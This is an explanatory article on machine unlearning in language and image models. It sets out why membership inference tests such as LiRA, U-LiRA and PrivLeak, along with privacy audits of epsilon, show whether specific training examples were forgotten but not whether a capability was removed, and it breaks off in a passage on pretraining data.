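# Why membership tests on training examples do not show whether a capability has been removed from a model

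## What is the difference between removing training data and removing a capability?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data or, in a looser use of the term, to remove chosen knowledge or skills. The field grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to Cao and Yang, who used it in 2015 for systems that can forget particular data. Developers of large language models have since extended the term to cover copyrighted novels, artistic styles, toxic language and knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

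Suppose a company takes an existing language model and trains it further (fine-tunes it) on 1,000 worked additions, such as 47 + 38 = 85. The model's owner may later want the 1,000 examples deleted from the model, perhaps because their licence has lapsed, or may want the model to be unable to add. An engineer might well run the same procedure in either case, but the two requests have different criteria for success and need different evidence. A common check is a membership test, a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data. This test is directly relevant to whether the 1,000 examples were deleted, but it is much less clear what the result shows about whether the model can still add.

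### Deletion, and the model that never saw the data

The model's full training set is D. The 1,000 added examples are the forget set, F, whose influence should be removed. The rest of D is the retain set, R, whose influence should stay. The standard for success is a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on R alone.

Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the examples vary, so two runs on identical data end in slightly different models. The definitions therefore compare distributions of models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write Θ′ for the model after unlearning and Θ_R for a model retrained on R. Exact unlearning requires the two to have the same distribution:

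$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

Approximate unlearning requires only that the distributions lie within some tolerance τ of each other, on a stated measure of distance:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

The distance may concern the weights themselves or the model's behaviour on some range of prompts. One popular version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much any single record can affect a result. For every set S of possible models it requires

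$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a trait that 20% of retrained models have must turn up in roughly 18% to 22% of unlearned ones. Researchers can choose other distances. The retrained reference stays fixed whichever they choose.

Early work aimed at exact unlearning and set up training so that deleting data would require less retraining. In SISA training, for instance, engineers split the data into shards and train a separate sub-model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only the sub-model that saw the record. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge such schemes impractical for a large language model that is already trained and deployed, and full retraining prohibitively expensive at billions or trillions of parameters. Nearly all unlearning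 work on language models therefore uses approximate methods.

Under these definitions, whether deleting the 1,000 examples should also remove the ability to add depends on whether the model learned to add only from them, which its owner may not know. Suppose the model could already add before the fine-tuning, as most language models can to some degree. Then the retrained reference can add too, and a correctly unlearned model should still answer 85 to 47 + 38. If the examples also left no distinct trace, the correct response to the deletion request is to leave the weights unchanged, as Triantafillou and colleagues state explicitly. Now suppose the model learned to add only from the 1,000 examples. The retrained reference then cannot add, so a faithful deletion must also remove the skill, which Yoon and colleagues call a derived capability.

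### Removing what the model can do

A capability is the ability to succeed on a class of tasks, including tasks never seen in training. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a system with a capability removed should neither exhibit nor retain the knowledge or behaviours that a set of examples demonstrates, and should perform no worse on unrelated tasks. When the request is to remove the capability, the 1,000 additions are only samples of it, so a model that fails on 47 + 38 but gets 46 + 39 right has not lost the ability to add.

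Someone has to decide which abilities are "unrelated" to addition, and the training data does not settle the question. A story problem about apples might count as addition, and so might multiplication, which people do on paper by adding partial products. Yoon and colleagues call requests of this sort policy-defined and give harder examples. An instruction to forget bomb-making could cover only step-by-step recipes or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well. An instruction to forget that Paris is the capital of France leaves open whether the model may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Barez and colleagues add that a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge it has kept. For example, a model that can still count can, in principle, add by counting up. Largely for this reason, Barez and colleagues regard privacy as the most viable application of unlearning,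 since a deletion request concerns specific, identifiable records.

Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a retrained reference for the capability request: a model trained on D without S^full, where S^full is every example in D that shows the behaviour. The forget set may be only a small part of S^full. For addition, this reference is a model trained on no sums, while the reference for the deletion request is a model trained on everything in D except the 1,000 examples. The two are the same if the 1,000 examples are all the additions in D. Otherwise they can differ greatly, most obviously when the examples were unremarkable and the model never memorised them. Removing the capability then requires a large change to the weights, whereas deletion requires almost none.

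Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the sketch has limits. In practice, nobody may be able to list S^full. A more serious problem is that some general capabilities (their example is edge detection, finding the outlines in an image) may arise from so many different training examples that there is no natural subset to leave out. Addition seems to be another such capability. Receipts, football scores, ages in obituaries and a great deal of computer code all contain sums, and a model trained on a corpus stripped of all of them would differ from the original in much besides arithmetic. For capabilities like this, there may be no sensible retrained reference even in principle, so the owner has to rely on a policy that lists which tasks the model must fail and which it must still be able to do.

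### Who gets to use the word

Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only the deletion of a precisely specified forget set, judged against a model retrained without it. Their main objection is that the term implies equivalence to a retrained model, but many papers justify using it by showing that the model no longer answers questions about the forget set correctly. If the forget set covered arithmetic, a model that replied "I don't know" to every sum would pass this test perfectly, but it could be further from the retrained model than the original model was. They propose other names for other aims, including "suppression" for lowering the likelihood of certain outputs, "obfuscation" for scrambling internal representations, "editing" for replacing one fact with another, and "alignment" for training the model to refuse.

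There are also good reasons for the broader use of "unlearning", which includes removing capabilities. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Varshney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as eliminating undesirable data influence "and the associated model capabilities", and the capabilities are what matter for safety work. A developer who fears that a model will explain how to culture a pathogen gains little from matching a reference model retrained without F if the reference learned the same protocol from another document. Often the developer has no access to the original training data, or cannot afford to retrain a frontier model to find out how the reference would behave. The reference may also be a poor target, because without the evidence in F it can make up an answer where a refusal would serve users better.

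Yoon and colleagues raise these objections themselves. They answer that each describes a legitimate objective, but one that differs from removing the influence of a dataset and should have another name. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that the qualifier also fixes what counts as evidence. The distinction seems right, but the proposed vocabulary conflicts with that of Triantafillou and colleagues, who draw a closely related distinction and assign the names the other way round. They use "untraining" for deleting the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the behaviour those examples represent. Surveys have kept "unlearning" as the umbrella term. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by whether they seek to remove internal knowledge or only to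 suppress its effects on behaviour. Because careful papers have given the word opposite meanings in the same year, a claim that a model has "unlearned" something is hard to interpret without knowing which reference, if any, the researchers compared the model with.

### The common methods and benchmarks

Researchers use much the same algorithms to remove training data and to remove a capability, so the method does not distinguish the two goals either. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, adjusting the weights to increase the model's prediction error on those examples. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the forget-set answers relative to the original model, with updates that shrink once an answer has become unlikely. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method because gradient ascent can increase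 the error without limit, and the model soon produces gibberish on everything. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. It pushes them towards a fixed random direction on the unwanted text while keeping them near their original values on ordinary text.

Applied to the additions, gradient ascent makes "85" less likely after "47 + 38 =". Its objective contains no term for 46 + 39, so an experimenter has to test whether the damage spreads to other sums, or to arithmetic in general. RMU has a broader target. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed it to remove a whole distribution of hazardous knowledge from limited samples. They concede, though, that a method which edits only three layers of a network perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it. RMU would then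 be a case of suppression in the broad sense, meaning a change that stops a model from showing a capability while what supports it remains in the weights.

Four benchmarks recur in this literature, and TOFU comes closest to the retrained reference. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all of them and set the task of forgetting 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the fine-tuning data is the only possible source of the knowledge, and a model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors makes a clean reference. For each forget-set question, they compute the ratio of the probability the model assigns to wrong answers to the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the right one. They then compare these ratios for the unlearned model and the reference using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov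 test, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and call the test's p-value "forget quality". A high value counts as good forgetting, although it shows only that the test found no difference. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality depends heavily on whether one uses the original or the paraphrased answers. According to Yoon and colleagues, some later papers run TOFU without the reference model and only count failures to reproduce the answer.

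*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests methods for making models forget real text, either a collection of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, and scores the results on six criteria. Three concern the data owner: whether the model still reproduces the text, whether it still answers questions about the content, and whether a membership test can still detect that the text was in its training data. The other three concern the company running the model: whether general performance is preserved, whether the method can handle large forget sets, and whether it can handle repeated requests. MUSE compares the membership score to that of a retrained model, but for reproduction and question-answering it treats a lower score as better. In the Harry Potter task, however, the retain set consists of fan-wiki pages about the same books, so a model retrained on it might legitimately answer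 some of the questions. Both TOFU and MUSE remain in use, and *GROM* (2026), which presents a method that avoids iterative fine-tuning, reports results on each.

RWKU covers real-world knowledge that a model learned in its ordinary training. According to Yoon and colleagues, researchers score models on it using fill-in-the-blank and question-and-answer prompts, membership tests and adversarial attempts to elicit the knowledge, without comparing the results with those of a retrained model. A good score therefore indicates that the knowledge is hard to elicit with those probes, but not that the model matches one that never had it.

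WMDP has the least to do with data deletion. Li and colleagues assembled 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A method succeeds if accuracy on these questions falls towards 25%, the score expected from guessing, while scores on general benchmarks hold up. RMU cut the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by one percentage point. The MMLU average hides another instance of the boundary problem, because the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

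Li and colleagues did not take their forget set from the models' training data. For biosecurity, they collected scientific papers related to the test questions, as samples of the kind of knowledge they wanted to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that forget sets in work on large pretrained models may not have been part of the training data. If they were not, those particular documents had no influence on training to delete, and a membership test that correctly classifies them as unseen would have given the same result before unlearning.

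## How does a membership test work?

A membership test predicts whether an example was in a model's training data. Examples that were in the data are called members, and those that were not are called non-members. Security researchers call the test a membership inference attack because they are concerned with outsiders who use it to learn private information. In an example from Lee and colleagues, someone who can tell that a patient's record was used to train a medical model can link the patient to a disease, even if the model never reproduces any of the record.

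### A threshold on the loss

The simplest test uses the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a question with one right answer, the usual loss is

$$\ell = -\log p$$

where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. A model that gives "85" a probability of 0.94 after "47 + 38 =" has a loss of about 0.06 on this example, and a model that gives it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. The tester picks a threshold and labels every example with a lower loss a member. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, credit this test to Yeom and colleagues, the team behind *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017).

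Members tend to have lower losses than non-members because each training step makes a small adjustment to the weights that lowers the loss on a handful of training examples. Part of this improvement spreads to similar examples, so training on 47 + 38 also improves the answer to 46 + 39. The rest is specific to the training example, for instance because the model has begun to store the string "47 + 38 = 85". A membership test relies on this example-specific improvement, which non-members lack.

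A model's generalization gap is the difference between its results on its training examples and its results on unseen examples of the same kind. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* concludes that overfitting, which produces a large gap, is enough to make common kinds of model vulnerable to membership tests. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracks the success of a much stronger test, and proposes the ratio as a warning sign that takes little compute and does not require running an attack.

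### Measuring how well a test does

A strict threshold catches few members and wrongly accuses few non-members, while a lax one does more of both. The share of members that a test flags is its true-positive rate, and the share of non-members that it flags is its false-positive rate. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that the test scores a random member above a random non-member:

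$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr[s(\text{member}) > s(\text{non-member})]$$

Suppose three members score 9, 7 and 4, and three non-members score 8, 3 and 2. The member scores higher in seven of the nine possible member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78, compared with 0.5 for chance.

Carlini and colleagues argue that an average of this kind is the wrong measure for privacy. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right about each user 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, even though the first severely violates the privacy of the users it identifies and the second is useless in practice. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

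How well the loss-threshold test appears to work depends on the measure used. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the other half as non-members. The loss test was correct about 60% of the time. Yet among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest losses, every image was a non-member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified no members at all. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) reports the same pattern in another CIFAR-10 model, where the loss test reached an AUC of 0.61 but barely beat chance at low false-positive rates.

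### The likelihood ratio attack

The loss test makes mistakes because it applies one threshold to all examples, and some are easier to predict than others. Nearly any language model gives "4" a high probability after "2 + 2 =", so the test will flag that sum as a member even if it wasn't in the training data. A harder sum that the model did train on may have a higher loss and be missed. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, addresses this by estimating separately for each example how confident the model would be with and without training on it.

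In principle, the tester wants the ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\text{model} \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(\text{model} \mid \text{trained without } x)}$$

A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, states that a threshold on this ratio gives the highest true-positive rate achievable at any given false-positive rate. Nobody can compute the probability of a whole network's weights, however, so LiRA replaces the model with one number, its confidence in the right answer for x. The procedure then has four steps:

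1. Train a set of shadow models, which imitate the target model's training on random samples of similar data. Include x in the training data of half of them and leave it out for the rest.
2. Record each shadow model's confidence p in the right answer and convert it to log(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds.
3. Fit a Gaussian (a bell curve) to the values from the models that trained on x, and another to the values from the models that did not. Each requires only a mean and a variance.
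4. Compute the same log-odds for the target model, read off the height of both curves at that value, and divide the first by the second.

Step 2 converts confidences to log-odds because confidences lie between 0 and 1 and tend to bunch up at one end, where a Gaussian fits badly. Log-odds can take any value, and Carlini and colleagues found them roughly normal in practice.

An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. The tester wants to know whether the company's model trained on 47 + 38 = 85, and fine-tunes 64 copies of the original language model on random collections of additions, 32 with this sum and 32 without. Among the copies that trained on it, the log-odds have a mean of 3.0, which corresponds to a confidence of about 95%. Among the others the mean is 1.5, or about 82%. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. The company's model gives "85" a probability of 0.94,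 so its log-odds are log(0.94/0.06) ≈ 2.75. The two densities there are

$$\mathcal{N}(2.75;\,3.0,\,0.5^2) \approx 0.70, \qquad \mathcal{N}(2.75;\,1.5,\,0.5^2) \approx 0.035$$

and their ratio is about 20. If the sum had an even chance of being a member beforehand, it now has a chance of 20/21, about 95%. If only one candidate in a thousand is a member, the chance is still only about 2%, which is one more reason to care about false positives.

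The company's model gives 2 + 2 = 4 a probability of 0.999, so the loss test would rate it a likelier member than 47 + 38. But suppose the shadow models average 7.0 in log-odds when trained on it and 6.9 when not, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. The target's value is 6.9, so the ratio is about 0.98, which is almost no evidence either way. In both cases, the shadow models that never trained on the sum usually get it right because they can add. LiRA uses these models as its baseline, so it measures only the additional effect of training on that particular example.

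Carlini and colleagues compared the two tests on image classifiers and a small GPT-2 language model, using 256 shadow models for each dataset. The datasets included CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text.

| Dataset | Loss test: accuracy | LiRA: accuracy | Loss test: members found at 0.1% false positives | LiRA: members found at 0.1% false positives |
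|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 63.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 82.6% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 | 50.0% | 65.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The gain in average accuracy on images is modest, and nearly all the improvement is in the confident identifications. These also track the generalization gap less closely. LiRA's AUC rose with the gap across the image datasets, but at low false-positive rates LiRA found more members in the CIFAR-10 models than in models trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The CIFAR-10 models had nevertheless generalized better, with 90% test accuracy against 65%. A model can have a small average gap and still strongly memorise a few unusual examples.

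The drawback of LiRA is that it requires training shadow models. One set can serve for every example if each model trains on a random half of the data, since each example is then in about half of the training sets. An "offline" version needs less compute because it trains only models without the example, then measures how far the target's confidence lies above theirs. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, it found at most a fifth fewer members than the full version at a 0.1% false-positive rate. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes LiRA as the primary benchmark for new membership tests. But if the target model cost millions to train, even a few dozen shadow models are too expensive.

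### Forgotten or never seen

After unlearning, the target model may resemble neither of LiRA's two groups of shadow models, because it has trained on the example and then gone through a further procedure. Suppose the company runs gradient ascent on 47 + 38 = 85 until the model gives "85" a probability of only 2%, or log-odds of about −4. A model that never trained on the sum would give "85" about 82%, so the low confidence is a sign that someone has tried to delete the example. Yet with the invented curves above, the ordinary ratio is about e^−37.5, which would be taken as overwhelming evidence that the model never trained on the sum.

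Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, therefore changed the comparison. They assume that the attacker knows the unlearning algorithm and can run it. For each shadow model, the attacker runs the algorithm many times with different forget sets. The attacker then fits one Gaussian to the example's confidence in models that trained on it and then unlearned it, and the other to its confidence in models that never saw it. In the addition example, the first Gaussian would now be centred near −4 and the second would stay at 1.5, and the company's model would clearly fit the first.

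Unlearning can make deleted examples easier to identify if it raises the model's error on them too far. Kurmanji and colleagues found this when they tested SCRUB, an unlearning method that raises the error on the forget set as far as it can. In a simple attack, a classifier was trained to separate the unlearned model's losses on forgotten pictures from its losses on test pictures, so an accuracy of 50% would mean perfect protection. When the forget set was 100 pictures from one CIFAR-10 class, the attack's accuracy was 65% on the original network and 78% after SCRUB. Kurmanji and colleagues then added a step that rewinds the model to an earlier checkpoint, where its error on the forget set is closest to its error on comparable unseen pictures. The attack's accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 54% for a model retrained without the forget set.

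Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, developed the same idea into a test they call U-LiRA. If A is the training algorithm, U the unlearning algorithm and z the example, the two groups of models are

$$\mathbb{Q}_1 = \{U(A(D \cup \{z\}), z)\}, \qquad \mathbb{Q}_0 = \{A(D \setminus \{z\})\}$$

with the dataset D drawn afresh each time. U-LiRA converts the two densities at the target's log-odds into a probability that the model trained on z and then unlearned it:

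$$p_{\text{forgotten}} = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal{N}(\phi;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}$$

Here φ is the log-odds. Perfect unlearning would give 1/2 for every example in the forget set. Hayes and colleagues mention a third possibility, that an example was in the training data and nobody asked to delete it, but leave it out of the main test. This possibility has some practical importance because several unlearning methods made retained examples easier to identify. One method did so for nearly 70% of the retained pictures the team examined.

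The experiments show how much training the test can require. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 small image networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and unlearned 40 different sets of 200 pictures from each, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Training language models from scratch would have taken too much compute, so they fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 instead. They did this 20 times on about 1,000 ordinary examples, and 20 times on the same examples plus 300 hand-made ones, a third of which were random strings of characters. They then unlearned the added examples. In one run on the random strings, the attack was least accurate after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth, it was as accurate as it had been before unlearning began, because the losses had risen above those of a model that had never seen the strings.

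U-LiRA is sometimes weaker than the best possible test. For example, it loses power when an unlearning algorithm leaves the log-odds in two clusters, because a single Gaussian fits them poorly. If the test is weak or the comparison group is badly chosen, failing to detect traces is little evidence that they are gone.

### PrivLeak

MUSE uses a cheaper test that needs no shadow models. Lee and colleagues score each text with Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the least probable words in it, on the reasoning that a text from the training data should contain fewer words to which the model gives a very low probability. They compute the AUC for separating the forget set from a holdout set of similar, unseen texts, once for the unlearned model and once for the retrained reference. PrivLeak is the relative difference:

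$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The test compares the model's score with the retrained model's score rather than with 0.5, to allow for differences between the forget set and the holdout set that are unrelated to training. The result is reported as a percentage, and values between −5 and 5 are accepted.

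Lee and colleagues orient the score so that members normally get lower values than non-members, the reverse of the convention used above. A test that separates the groups almost perfectly therefore has an AUC near 0. In the news task, the retrained model has an AUC of 0.47 and the original model an AUC of almost 0, which gives the original a PrivLeak of −99.8. A large negative PrivLeak means that the forgotten texts still look like training data, and a large positive one means that they look less like training data than texts the model was never trained on.

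In this task, NPO missed the PrivLeak target in both directions, depending on how the experimenters protected the retained material. When they combined it with ordinary training on the retain set, PrivLeak was 105.8, which implies an AUC of about 0.97. When they instead penalized departures from the original model's predictions on the retain set, PrivLeak was −95.8, barely better than no unlearning. Plain gradient ascent came closest to the target at 5.2, but the resulting model's score on questions about the retained articles fell from 55.2 to 0. A model can therefore score near the target on a membership test because it is too damaged to tell one text from another.

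The retrained model has a PrivLeak of 0 by definition, but it still scored 33.1 on questions about the forgotten news articles, compared with 63.9 for the original model. A model can therefore match the retrained model's PrivLeak and still contain a fair amount of the information the articles reported.

*GROM* reports PrivLeak values of −3.80 on the news task and −0.22 on the Harry Potter task, both within the accepted range. *EvoMU* (2026) also reports PrivLeak, but cautions that Min-K% Prob can be sensitive to the choice of texts and vary a good deal between random samples of the same dataset.

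### From test results to a bound on ε

A PrivLeak of −3.80 does not translate into any formal guarantee. The differential-privacy definition of unlearning does offer one, through its parameter ε. Some algorithms come with a mathematical proof that ε is below a stated value. A membership test can check such claims, because a small ε limits how well any test can do. With δ = 0, the definition implies

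$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Suppose a test flags 60% of forgotten examples and 3% of examples the model never saw. Then e^ε must be at least 20, so ε must be at least 3.0. A developer who had claimed ε = 1 would be wrong, because at ε = 1 the test could flag at most about 8% of the forgotten examples.

The tester has to estimate these rates from a limited number of training runs and allow for chance. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) found that an auditor that only tells two forget sets apart gets a lower bound of zero from ten runs, even if it makes no mistakes. Their own auditor gets more information from each run by making many guesses at once.

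The test divides a pool of candidate data into m batches and randomly selects half of them. The selected batches go into the training data along with the retain set, and the unlearning algorithm then removes them. The remaining batches never enter training. Given only the finished model, the auditor guesses "in" for some batches and "out" for an equal number, and may abstain on the rest. The guesses come from a LiRA-style comparison, which uses 50 earlier runs to fit two Gaussians to each example's log-odds, one for runs where its batch was in and one for runs where it was out. If unlearning has worked, about half the guesses should be right.

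The bound follows from a short argument. If the algorithm satisfies the definition with parameter ε, every unlearned model is within ε of the same reference, a model trained without any of the candidate batches. Any two selections of batches must then produce models within 2ε of each other. There are M equally likely selections, so the probability that any particular one is correct, given the auditor's guesses, can be at most

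$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon} + M - 1}$$

With two batches there are two possible selections. If an auditor could reliably name the right one 95% of the time, e^(2ε) would have to be at least 19, so ε would be at least about 1.5. With thousands of batches there are far more selections, which makes much larger bounds possible. Sarmasarkar and colleagues count how many selections would agree with the guesses on a given number of batches, calculate how likely the observed average score would be for each ε, and report the largest ε they can reject at the 5% level. The Gaussians affect only the quality of the guesses, so the bound remains valid even if the Gaussians fit badly.

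They applied the auditor to an image network trained on CIFAR-100, with 4,500 pictures as candidates, and to a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The clearest failure was a Hessian-based method, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would change without the forget set and then adds noise. Its proof assumes a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks do not have. On CIFAR-100 the auditor found that ε was at least 142.5. This does not disprove the theorem, because the experiment violated its assumption. For this network, the result refutes a guarantee with δ = 0, but it is only a strong warning about the published guarantee, which allows a small positive δ. The audit's main analysis covers only δ = 0. Sarmasarkar and colleagues extend it to positive δ, but with thousands of batches even δ = 10^−10 makes the extended bound uninformative.

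Three other methods also received large bounds on CIFAR-100, but they came with no formal claim that the audit could contradict. The bounds were 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retain set alone, 79.5 for gradient ascent on the forget set, and high at some settings for a mixture of the two. These figures rule out any future claim of a small ε with δ = 0 for the same methods in the same setting. The audit did not refute the guarantees for model clipping or rewind-to-delete, the two algorithms whose proofs do cover neural networks.

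These results do not show that model clipping works, because the auditor's result is only a lower bound on ε. It can be near zero because ε is tiny, or because ε is huge and the auditor guessed badly. For model clipping, the bound stayed near zero even when the developers' own guarantee was as loose as ε = 100,000, which permits almost any trace of the data to remain. Gradient ascent also had a low bound on Shakespeare, 0.17, but its bound on CIFAR-100 was 79.5. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tried the audit on simple convex problems, where the true behaviour is easier to analyse. The bounds there were closer to the guaranteed values, but those from the two-way comparison could not exceed about 10.2 even with 200,000 test points. To establish that ε is small, a developer needs an upper bound, which has to come from a proof about the algorithm, and the proof's assumptions must hold for the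 model in question.

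## When does a chance-level membership score show that examples were forgotten?

After unlearning, a developer may report that a membership test gives the forget set an AUC of 0.5. This shows only that one score could not separate the forget set from one group of unseen examples. The developer usually wants to claim that the model now treats the forget set as a model retrained without it would. The AUC does not support that claim if the test was weak, if the unseen examples were a poor comparison, or if unlearned examples differ from unseen ones in ways the score does not measure. Even if the claim is true, it covers only the examples, not any skill the model learned from them.

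### How strong the attack is

Hayes and colleagues sort the membership tests used on unlearned models into two types. Population attacks apply one decision rule to every example, while per-example attacks such as U-LiRA fit a separate rule to each. Most unlearning papers had used population attacks. The team tried several on CIFAR-10 and kept the best, the simple classifier attack that Kurmanji and colleagues had run against SCRUB. This attack had an advantage over U-LiRA because it trained on outputs from the model under attack, whereas U-LiRA learned only from shadow models.

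Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The two most successful unlearning methods were SCRUB and an ℓ1-sparse method, which pushes many of the network's weights towards zero while fine-tuning it on the retain set. The population attack's accuracy fell below 55% against these two methods, which looks like nearly complete forgetting, but U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large. If the population attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would have scored between 58% and 62%. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the population attack, which takes less compute, may be good enough for choosing between methods, even though it understates how much of a trace each one leaves.

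The gap also appeared in the language model PaLM 2. Hayes and colleagues added examples to its fine-tuning data, some containing invented private facts, such as a person's salary, and others giving false answers to simple questions. When they tried to remove these examples by training the model further on the retained ones, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at around 80% or higher, while the population attack made the removal look much more successful.

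One unlearning procedure was designed to defeat U-LiRA on random strings. It stopped unlearning each string as soon as the model assigned it a lower probability than models never trained on it did. But the probabilities of many strings kept falling after the procedure had stopped unlearning them, probably because the model was learning to assign a high loss to any random string. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

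U-LiRA's reliance on Gaussians can also produce a misleading chance-level score. For one CIFAR-10 picture whose log-odds had a long tail after unlearning, U-LiRA was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% when a more flexible curve replaced the Gaussians. Results can also vary randomly between models. Hayes and colleagues trained and unlearned 100 models on another picture, changing only the order of the data, and U-LiRA classified the picture as not in the training data for ten of the models. An auditor who tested only one of those ten would have concluded that the picture had been forgotten.

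### Which examples the auditor tests

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that auditors also underestimate the remaining traces when they pick examples at random. A model memorises most of its training examples only slightly, so a random sample contains few that a membership test would detect even without unlearning. Their framework, RULI, first uses LiRA to find 600 pictures that a model memorises strongly and 600 that it hardly memorises. It includes both groups in the unlearning experiment but scores the attack only on the strongly memorised ones. The attack works much like U-LiRA but uses flexible curves instead of Gaussians.

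The results below are for CIFAR-10. GA+ is gradient ascent on the forget set followed by fine-tuning on the retain set, and NegGrad+ does both at once.

| Unlearning method | Random pictures: AUC | Random pictures: found at 1% false positives | Memorised pictures: AUC | Memorised pictures: found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.45 | 1% | 0.57 | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3% | 0.74 | 8.5% |
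| GA+ | 0.56 | 7% | 0.76 | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.52 | 4% | 0.78 | 18.5% |

On random pictures, SCRUB and NegGrad+ would both score close enough to chance to pass. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that the memorised pictures remain exposed to membership tests because these methods average their updates over batches, which makes the updates too weak for the pictures that need the largest change. They did not test this explanation.

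A further comparison tests the choice of pictures and the choice of attack separately. On SCRUB, with random pictures from a single class, a version of U-LiRA found 1.1% of the forgotten pictures at a 1% false-positive rate, which is about the same as guessing. Using RULI's attack on pictures chosen in the same way raised this only to 1.7%, while using U-LiRA on memorised pictures raised it to 8.6%. RULI's attack on memorised pictures found 11.8%.

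The ℓ1-sparse method looks best in the table partly because it damages memorised examples in general. After unlearning, the network correctly classified only 45% of the memorised pictures it was supposed to keep, compared with 96% for a retrained network. Naderloui and colleagues therefore ran a second test to distinguish the outputs of an unlearned model that had trained on the picture from those of a retrained model that had not. For the ℓ1-sparse method, the ordinary test was right 54.4% of the time and the second test 81.1%. The second score shows that the unlearned model does not match the retrained one, which a near-chance score on the ordinary test would not have revealed. It does not prove that a trace of any particular picture survives, since general differences between the two models can be enough for the test to succeed.

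### Text from pretraining

The language-model results so far come from small fine-tuning sets that the models were trained on repeatedly. PaLM 2 was trained on each of its examples 15 times. Naderloui and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models and then made them unlearn short word sequences. They could still find up to 54% of those sequences at a 1% false-positive rate. Membership tests do much worse on pretraining data, the huge body of text a language model first learns from.

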